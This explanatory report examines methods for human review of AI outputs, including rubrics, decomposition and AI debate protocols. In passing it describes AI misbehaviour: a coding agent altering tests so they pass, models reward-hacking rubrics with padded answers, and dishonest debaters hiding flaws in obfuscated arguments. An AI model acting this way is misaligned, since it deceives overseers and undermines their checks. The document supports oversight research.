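average squared error = (shared error)² + (scatter)².

| | Shared error | Scatter | Typical error (square root of the average) |
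|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Good rubric | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Rubric that omits a serious weakness | 20 | 5 | 21 |

Cutting the scatter from 15 points to 5 helps as much as averaging nine independent reviewers, but it does not reduce the error that reviewers share. In the last row, the reviewers agree more closely but are less accurate than they were without a rubric. An organisation that measured only agreement would rate the two rubrics as equally successful.

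### Formulas against expert judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts' predictions and those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as which parolees would reoffend. The formulas almost always did at least as well. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000 and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%.

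Experts may collect the right information and then combine it badly. In a 2013 meta-analysis of hiring and admissions, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that predictions of job performance correlated 0.44 with actual performance when a formula combined the information, and 0.28 when experts combined it in their heads. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a formula that gives each factor equal weight often beats expert judgement.

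A formula can't account for facts that nobody included in it. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict that he will go this week too, even if he has just broken his leg. Similarly, if a reviewer finds that an AI invented the data in a report, high scores for clarity and structure shouldn't be enough for the report to pass. A sensible rule would average the ordinary scores but let any critical fault block approval.

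### Structured interviews and separate assessments

In a structured job interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-estimated how well interviews and other methods predict job performance. Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* gives the new correlations as 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, down from 0.51 and 0.38 in a 1998 review. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, the better-rated of two random candidates is the better worker 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one.

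The size of this advantage is disputed because employers never see how rejected candidates would have performed, so researchers have to correct for the missing data. Sackett and colleagues think that earlier researchers overcorrected. In 2012, Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt re-estimated similar figures with different corrections, and in 2016 Schmidt, Oh and Jonathan Shaffer estimated the validity of both kinds of interview at about 0.58. The case for structured interviews therefore depends partly on which correction is used.

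Kahneman designed a structured interview for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before moving to the next. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them add an overall intuitive rating at the end. The sum of the six scores predicted recruits' performance much better than the army's previous interviews had, and the final intuitive rating did about as well as the sum.

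In 2019 Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned this into a procedure for business decisions called the mediating assessments protocol. The decision-makers list the important questions in advance, have each one assessed separately on the facts, and discuss the overall decision only once they have all the assessments. This should stop an early impression from biasing the later judgements. A company deciding whether to release a model could assess the model's honesty, dangerous abilities and safeguards this way. But the support for the protocol comes mainly from research on interviews, not from controlled trials of the protocol itself.

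### Checklists in surgery and code inspection

In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world adopted a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%. David Urbach and colleagues found almost no change at 101 hospitals in Ontario. Deaths there went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, differences that could easily be due to chance.

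Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, so other changes could have affected the results. A trial at two Norwegian hospitals randomised the order in which surgical departments adopted the checklist, and the complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The results may be mixed because some surgical teams carry out each check while others just tick the boxes. Reviewers who approve an AI agent's requests without reading them could easily tick the boxes without doing the checks, too.

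Checklists for software review have a weaker record. In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili had students look for faults in specifications. Students with a general checklist found no more faults than students with no guidance. Students who worked through detailed questions about one class of fault found more. An experiment with professional developers supported this result, but replications with students in Italy and Sweden found no clear advantage for the detailed questions.

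A more recent experiment suggests that much of the benefit may come from telling people what to look for. In 2022 Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 150 developers to review code containing a security hole. Developers who were told to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the code.

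### Weighting experts by their test scores

Roger Cooke's method, developed in the Netherlands, is a structured way to decide which experts to believe. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows. For each question, they give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being above the truth, a middle value with a 50% chance and a high value with a 95% chance. If an expert judges these chances accurately, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

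If *s*ᵢ is the share that actually falls in each band, *p*ᵢ is the share that should, and *N* is the number of questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

An expert whose ranges contain 16 of 20 true answers, with two misses on each side and the rest evenly split, scores about 0.62. If the ranges contain only 10, again with even splits, the score is about 0.0001. To get the expert's weight on the real question, the organiser multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be right by giving very wide ranges. Experts with very poor calibration usually get no weight.

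Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies, using most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results. Weighted answers had a better combined score than equal-weight averages in 26 of the 33 studies because they were much more precise, although the equal-weight averages were better calibrated. The method lets reviewers of AI outputs use confidence without taking it on trust. But it can't remove an error that the best reviewers share, and weighting recovered little of the lost accuracy in Kohli's panel of AI judges.

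### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long worried about confirmation bias. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed a method to reduce it, which he set out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. It has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including assumptions and anything that is missing but should be there.
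3. Draw a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Work down each column, trying to disprove the hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong or faked.
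7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are.
8. List future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests pass. The code may work, the tests may be too weak to expose a fault, or the agent may have altered the tests. The passing result fits all three hypotheses, so the reviewer deletes it from the table at step 4. An unexplained edit to the test file fits the last hypothesis much better than the others, so the reviewer should give it more weight than even a hundred passing tests.

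The scoring rule in step 5 is harder to defend. In a common version, analysts rate each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give an example in which five pieces of evidence are rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one hypothesis and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another. The rule favours the second hypothesis, although four of the five items strongly support the first. It also ignores base rates, or how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

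### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly chose half to be trained in it and use it, and let the other half work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe. Under Bayes' rule, treating the traits as independent, the man had a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda, 31% to the Dengo, 15% to the Bango and 8% to the Acanda.

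| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total probability given to the four tribes (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Analysts who chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Analysts who used the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Random numbers would have given an average error of 0.33. The bottom two rows come from *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), which studied the analysts' written work.

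Even a careful analyst could reach the wrong answer by ignoring the tribes' sizes. Without them, an otherwise perfect calculation gives the Acanda a 36% chance and the Conda 33%, although the Acanda are only 5% of the population. A method that encourages everyone to leave out the same information can therefore lead them all to make the same error.

The training had one clear benefit, which was that trained analysts were much better at judging which traits were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 for untrained analysts. But this skill didn't make their final probabilities more accurate, and the method didn't make their reasoning more consistent. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached final conclusions that contradicted their own tables, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose work could be checked reached conclusions that matched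 their work.

Adjusting the analysts' answers mathematically afterwards helped much more. Rescaling each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and averaging the rescaled answers of all 50 brought the reduction to 61%. Averaging groups of only three achieved most of the gain from averaging. Averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount, so averaging was mainly removing scatter. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which it couldn't do with random numbers.

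### The defenders' reply

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested the method with vaguer evidence, because supporters can object that analysts rarely get exact percentages or a complete list of hypotheses. In the experiment, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, from phrases such as "highly likely" and reports by informants of varying reliability. People who used the method were no more consistent or logical than those who didn't. The evidence was too vague for there to be a correct answer, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy directly.

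Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which users of the method tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. This got worse when the overlap was more obvious. Anyone using such a table to review ten papers that share one hidden assumption could easily count that assumption ten times.

Some older results are slightly more favourable. An experiment by MITRE (2004), an American research organisation, had just 24 participants and found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among those without experience in intelligence work. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce cite two experiments from 2000, one of which found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy. They point out that the early studies didn't fully reproduce real working conditions.

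Artner and colleagues also looked at a small sample of real intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. The analysts who used them may have been more thorough or had more time. Supporters also value the method because a colleague can see from the table how an analyst reached a conclusion. Heuer called the count of inconsistent evidence a rough ranking and insisted that the analyst, not the table, must decide.

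Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That argument is reasonable for the scoring, but the experiments gave people the hypotheses, so they couldn't show whether the method's first step helps analysts think of new ones. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, so the results describe the method as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it. A reviewer could reasonably keep the list of alternatives and the search for evidence that distinguishes between them, and drop the scoring rule.

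Other ways of reducing confirmation bias may work better. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues report that training helped in an experiment that included most of one European country's risk analysts. But less bias doesn't guarantee more accurate conclusions.

### Rubrics for judging AI outputs

Detailed rubrics can make graders agree much more closely. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) cites a study in which four instructors marked 20 physics answers. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 with a rubric for overall quality and 0.94 with a checklist of specific points. For middling answers, the checklist raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.89. Graders most need help with these answers, because nearly everyone recognises excellent and terrible work.

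Accuracy depends on who wrote the rubric. In *RubricBench* (2026), people choosing the better of two AI answers were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% with rubrics written by an AI model. Guessing would have given 50%. For AI judges, the figures were 83% and 54%. No group worked without a rubric, so it is unclear how much the human-written rubrics helped and how much the AI-written ones hurt. The result is still a strong reason not to let an AI write the rubrics people use to judge AI outputs.

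People also disagree about what belongs in a rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people wrote their own rubrics for business case studies, averaging 10.7 items. Two people's rubrics for the same case differed in length by 3.6 items on average. Scores for an AI's answer to one case ranged from 0% to 100%. Giving everyone the same rubric would have hidden this disagreement without settling it.

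Rubrics seem to work best for minimum requirements. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared scientists' criticisms of AI-written research papers with rubrics written before the scientists had seen any of the papers. The rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses that the scientists found when reading as reviewers, and 89% of their criticisms of quality and impact. The second figure fell to 75% when the criticisms were pooled across papers, because coverage was lowest for the papers that drew the most criticism. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) similarly found that, in physics marking, AI and human graders agreed less on criteria that required interpretation.

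A grader can also follow a rubric too literally. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), human reviewers checked 3,851 answers graded by an AI and judged 11% of its evaluations incorrect. Apart from trouble reading handwriting, the AI's main mistakes were penalising valid methods that the rubric didn't list and being lenient towards wrong reasoning that followed the expected steps. A hurried person using the same rubric might well make the same mistakes.

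### Training on the rubric

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models, usually with another AI as the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a typical formula, which divides the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight of all criteria to get the reward. If every criterion rewards something the answer should contain, adding material can raise the score but never lower it, however long or confusing the answer becomes.

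Models can learn to exploit what a rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained with a rubric to answer medical questions. Leading AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The judges could apply the rubric correctly and still reward worse answers, because it omitted qualities such as precision, relevance and brevity.

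AI judges have their own biases, so their preferences don't prove that the answers got worse. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern with physicians' criteria that the developers had kept out of training. After training, scores for covering the expected points went up, while scores on the physicians' criteria went down. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters, so a worried parent would have had to search several pages for what to do. The reply also failed both of the physicians' criteria.

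The total score can also hide a decline in particular qualities. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into separate dimensions and found that some scores fell steadily as the total rose. They then compared answers with each other within each dimension, so that a high score on one couldn't make up for a low score on another, and training became more stable. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead fixes faults in the rubric before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of criteria at each training step.

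These experiments used AI judges, but people who score every item on a rubric could reward the same long, box-ticking answers. Reviewers can guard against this by adding an overall verdict after the separate scores, as Kahneman's interviewers did. If an answer scores 95% and the reviewer still thinks it is bad, the rubric is probably missing something.

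## Does splitting a task into smaller judgements help?

Reviewers who score an output with a rubric still have to read all of it. Decomposition divides the reading too, by splitting one large judgement into smaller ones that different people can make and then combining their answers.

Suppose an AI writes a 60-page report concluding that a drug shortens hospital stays. Few people could tell from reading it whether the conclusion is right. But one person can check that a cited trial exists, another that the report copied the trial's figures correctly, and a statistician that the calculation combining the trials' results is sound. If that calculation is too much for one person to check, the statistician can split the check into two questions, whether the formula suits the data and whether the code applies it correctly. Someone also has to judge whether the conclusion follows from these answers,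 and this step is easy to forget.

### Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

Two proposals from 2018 would use decomposition to train AI systems. In iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, a person works on a hard question by giving small parts of it to AI assistants and combining their answers. The developer trains a new model to imitate what the person and the assistants produce together. Copies of that model then become the person's assistants, and the process repeats. The researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the final model should be equivalent to one that imitates a tree of people, each doing a small task.

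In recursive reward modelling, from Jan Leike and colleagues, AI assistants help people evaluate AI outputs. The developer first trains the assistants on tasks that people can judge, such as checking a citation. People then use the assistants to rate whole reports, and the developer uses those ratings to train a model that writes reports. That model can later help people rate something harder.

Both proposals depend on people judging the small questions reliably and on someone combining the answers correctly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current proposals, including debate, assume one person can give a clear and correct answer to every small question.

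### How errors combine

If a report depends on 20 steps, reviewers judge each one correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they judge all 20 correctly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The effect of splitting on the final verdict depends on how the organisation combines the answers. Suppose it rejects a 20-step report if a reviewer objects to any step. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, it will reject 64% of sound reports. But it will accept less than 2% of reports with one faulty step, because the reviewer would have to miss the fault and raise no false alarm about the other 19 steps.

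Having several people judge each step helps a great deal if their errors are independent:

| Reviewers per step | Judgements needed | Chance that all 20 verdicts are right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 36% |
| Majority of three | 60 | 86% |
| Majority of five | 100 | 98% |

If 2% of steps would mislead every reviewer, however, no panel could get all 20 right more than 67% of the time.

An AI opponent can reduce a person's work by naming one step it claims is wrong, so that the person judges only that step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the AI that wrote the code traces through the function to defend it. The opponent then disputes one call to a library, the coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies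 that the live system runs a different version. The person only has to look up which version the live system runs.

If the opponent always finds the real fault, the person will catch it 95% of the time in the 20-step example. But an opponent that wants to win will also attack sound reports, choosing the step the person is most likely to misjudge. If it can always find a step the person would misjudge when there is one, the person will accept sound reports only 36% of the time, as before. The person's accuracy on the most misleading step then matters more than their average accuracy.

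### People who saw only one part

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment from autumn 2018 in which each person worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed their code and notes to someone new. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes received a ten-page document and spent all ten minutes reading it, and made the most progress when there was a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organisers couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether splitting tasks helps in general.

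The research organisation Ought (2020) tested something closer to checking a report. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. A claim passed only if all of its steps did.

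Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. These are the best results for the full arguments, which averaged 4.2 steps:

| | 24 true claims | 25 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10 | 1 |
| Failed | 14 | 24 |

The detection rate was 96%, but the false-alarm rate was 58%, as one would expect from a strict rule. Overall accuracy was 69%.

Ought chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data. Those settings put almost all the weight on the most sceptical of the seven or eight judges on each step. With the median judge and a higher pass mark, accuracy fell to 55%, barely better than rejecting every claim. A simpler version with quotations but no subclaims reached 65%, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra level of splitting helped.

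Missing context caused many of the mistakes. One false claim was that a film's characters were high-school activists, and the quotations referred to them as "kids" and "brats". They were immature adults, which was clear from the full review but not from any short quotation. Judges also overlooked missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed under a different setting.

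### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, people compared summaries with the passages or earlier summaries they were based on, so they never had to read the book. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

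To test the result, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular new books and rate the summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than those at any single level, because mistakes from every level accumulated.

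That model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to summarise it in stages, but people who check the summary still have to deal with the book's length. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had models write critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In 2024 Yekyung Kim and colleagues hired people to check 3,158 claims, one at a time, from AI-written summaries of 26 recent books that they had already read. Refuting a false claim generally took indirect reasoning about the story, which would be difficult for someone who had seen only one passage.

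### Judging long texts clause by clause

Smaller judgements can make reviewers agree much more closely. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating how faithful a summary is to its source. Raters either gave the whole summary one score or marked each clause as right or wrong, with the average as the score. The study used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers, with three raters for each. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between raters fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 for the stories, and from 14.0 to 7.8 on average across the whole study.

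Part of this improvement probably comes from averaging, since mistakes tend to cancel out across many judgements. The whole-summary scores for the stories also came from an earlier study with different raters. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so judging by clause made the ranking more certain without changing it. An average can also hide a serious error. A 20-clause summary that names the wrong murderer but gets everything else right scores 95%.

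Krishna and colleagues then calculated what would happen if each rater judged only a random half of the clauses. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking based on all the clauses, so the two would agree on which of two summaries was more faithful about 89–95% of the time. The spread between raters rose by 30–40%. Sampling worked because these summaries contained many errors. If only one of a summary's 20 clauses is wrong, a rater who judges half of them has a 50% chance of never seeing it.

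Judging half the clauses also saves less than half the time, because raters still have to read the source. In a test with planted errors, raters took a median of 116 seconds per clause on the first five clauses, but 41 seconds per clause overall. Highlighting the relevant passages by hand cut the 116 seconds to 60, but made almost no difference to overall speed or accuracy. Of five raters asked whether such highlights could replace reading the whole source, three said no and two said sometimes.

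### Peer review in ten parts

An organisation could also let an AI judge most of the parts and save people for the rest. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this idea on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They split peer review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. An AI scored every aspect, and a formula chose which ones a person should judge too. In its simplest form, the value of asking a person about an aspect is

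β² × (variance in the person's judgement that the AI's scores don't predict),

where β measures how strongly that unpredicted part affects the paper's overall score. The formula therefore favours aspects that are both important and hard for the AI to predict. An AI that always scores two points too high is easy to correct, so its disagreement with people doesn't justify asking them.

The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted the average score reviewers gave a paper on a 10-point scale. The AI was GPT-5-mini.

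| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| The AI's own overall score | 1.87 |
| The AI's scores on ten aspects, fitted to past reviews | 0.70 |
| Human judgements on all ten aspects | 0.48 |
| The AI's scores plus human judgements on three aspects | 0.48 |

The formula chose the same three aspects, evidence, originality and significance, for every paper, so the experiment supports using a fixed list of priorities more than choosing different questions for each paper. Choosing the aspects where the AI seemed most likely to disagree with people worked much worse.

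Tan and colleagues ran the experiment without reviewers. They used an AI to extract human judgements from old reviews, then predicted the scores in those same reviews, which makes the results look better than they should. In a stricter test, they used one reviewer's comments to predict the other reviewers' scores. Three aspects still gave 89–94% of the improvement over the AI alone that all ten gave. But matching reviewers' scores isn't the same as judging papers correctly, and they don't claim that the method saves time, since a reviewer must still read the paper.

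The formula never selected ethics for human judgement, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such aspects, whatever the formula selects. They also recommend that people fully review a random sample of papers, because otherwise nobody would notice the AI's mistakes on the other aspects.

### Faults visible only in the whole

In the drug report, one reviewer might confirm that patients left hospital sooner, and another that slightly more of them died. Neither may realise that some stays were shorter because the patients had died.

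Wu and colleagues found similar problems in novels. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A novel may also build up love or resentment through details that are each too small to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the summary of the whole book.

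A dishonest author can exploit this by making statements that are each true but misleading together. One remedy is to ask explicitly whether the answers support the conclusion, as Barnes and Christiano did in *Debate update*, their 2020 account of debates between people. But someone then has to judge how the parts fit together, which may be almost as hard as the original question.

Some of the parts may also remain fuzzy. In a safety assessment described by Bowkis and colleagues, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next AI agent is scheming, and a wrong answer could invalidate the assessment. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how often this holds in alignment research. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, and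 existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine them.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one.

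Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors below a certain number and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. Splitting either range in two leaves the honest debater with the same problem.

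Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for the dishonest debater, who picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports their answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, there is about a one in a thousand chance that ten of them are all true. The argument then almost certainly contains a false step, but even the debater may not know which step it is.

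Honest arguments can look the same, because they may also be long and fail if any step is wrong. If 1,000 steps contain one flaw, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If a false conclusion would require 100 flawed steps, the chance of finding at least one rises to 88%. Barnes and Christiano therefore think judges can trust only arguments that are short enough to check or robust enough to survive several mistakes. They expect the same limitation to affect iterated amplification.

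People can't always check every step either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form an AI can follow, but far too long to write out in steps a person can judge.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims.
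2. Another AI, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until the question is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover scores points by correctly saying whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low, and scores more for larger errors. Suppose a dishonest prover has hidden one false statement among 20 subclaims and doesn't know which one is false. The estimator can give each subclaim a 5% chance of being false. The prover then can't point to a large error, so hiding the flaw brings almost no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can generally keep the prover's reward low in this way without needing vastly more computing power than the prover.

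But a dishonest estimator could also cast a little doubt on every step of a sound argument. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answer to every subclaim and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever the answer to each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority. If the critic picks them at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being discredited, and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 20 steps that must all hold, a 5% chance that each step is wrong can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 20.

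The difference grows with each level of splitting. With *d* levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), which for three levels is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/160,000 when ρ is 20. Such a small reward would be hard to distinguish from the estimator's ordinary mistakes.

If the only available arguments for a true conclusion are unstable, the protocol rejects it. This is a safe mistake, but it could rule out many useful conclusions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. In a later version of the proof, they corrected an error in the definition of stability. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, has noted the lack of empirical tests and called for trials with human participants. Until someone runs them, it is unclear how often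 real arguments are stable enough.

### When to stop splitting

Splitting a question into *k* parts improves reviewers' accuracy only if they judge each part correctly with a probability above *p*^(1/*k*), where *p* is their probability of judging the whole question correctly. This assumes that they must get every part right and that their errors are independent. For a question they get right 80% of the time, they would need an accuracy above 94.6% on each of four parts, or above 97.8% on each of ten. One of the parts is judging whether the other answers support the conclusion. An organisation can measure these accuracies on questions with known answers, and should stop splitting when accuracy on the parts is too low.

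Reviewers' behaviour can also show that the parts are too small. They may spend most of their time working out the context, as some people did in the relay, or keep asking to see the rest of the document. If they disagree about the parts as much as they did about the whole, splitting has not made the question easier. If they approve every part but someone who reads the whole report finds a serious fault, the organisation has probably separated facts that people need to see together.

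Splitting can also turn an argument into an ever longer chain of steps that must all be correct. Each new step may contain an error that nobody can find. The organisation would do better to ask the AI for a shorter argument, or for separate lines of evidence that could still support the conclusion if one turned out to be wrong.

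## What have experiments with AI debate shown about human judges?

An organisation can also have two AI systems split a task by arguing for opposite answers while a person picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. The judge may only have to settle one narrow point, as in the earlier example of a disputed code change.

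Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, and that training AI systems to win debates would therefore make them honest. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They normally make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy represents ordinary training on human approval, where an AI argues to a rater unopposed.

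### How little a judge might have to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that a judge has to read to settle a debate. They call this number the debate query complexity. One of their protocols deals with a circuit, a computation broken into steps called gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no values into one.

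1. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate.
2. The other debater, Bob, either accepts Alice's work or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. With a million gates, Bob needs about 20 bits to identify a gate and the check takes three more, so the judge reads about 23 bits. A circuit a thousand times larger would add only about ten bits. The judge can't read much less than this, because settling an answer that depends on all *n* bits of the input takes at least log₂(*n*) bits.

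The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob can always find a wrong gate if there is one. A real debater may know that an answer is wrong but be unable to locate the flaw, as with obfuscated arguments. The proof also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake when checking a gate.

The number of bits is a poor guide to how much time a debate takes. The 23 bits leave out most of Alice's million values, which someone still has to produce, and checking a gate only takes a glance at a four-line table. In a real review, Bob might claim that a trial didn't randomise its patients properly. The answer is a single bit, but a statistician could need an afternoon to find it. The judge also has to understand enough of the argument to know what Bob is objecting to, and the people in the relay experiment spent much of their time on that kind of reading.

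Debate also relies on at least one debater being honest. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol without that assumption. The judge questions a single AI and restores it to a saved state between questions, so it can't tailor its answers to earlier questions. The protocol works only when a small share of wrong judgements wouldn't change the conclusion. In a test on a computation that used up to 67 million judgements, the protocol had to check a median of about 76. An image classifier made those judgements, so the test doesn't show how well the protocol would work with human judges.

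### Judges who make mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for arguments that hold even if a few of their subclaims are false, but it still assumes that the human judge is always right.

Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If just a few wrong answers would change her conclusion, Bob can object and she loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and Alice splits that one in turn. In the earlier example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If Alice is wrong about the majority, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of those favourable studies, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one she is wrong about, even if he doesn't know where the flaw is.

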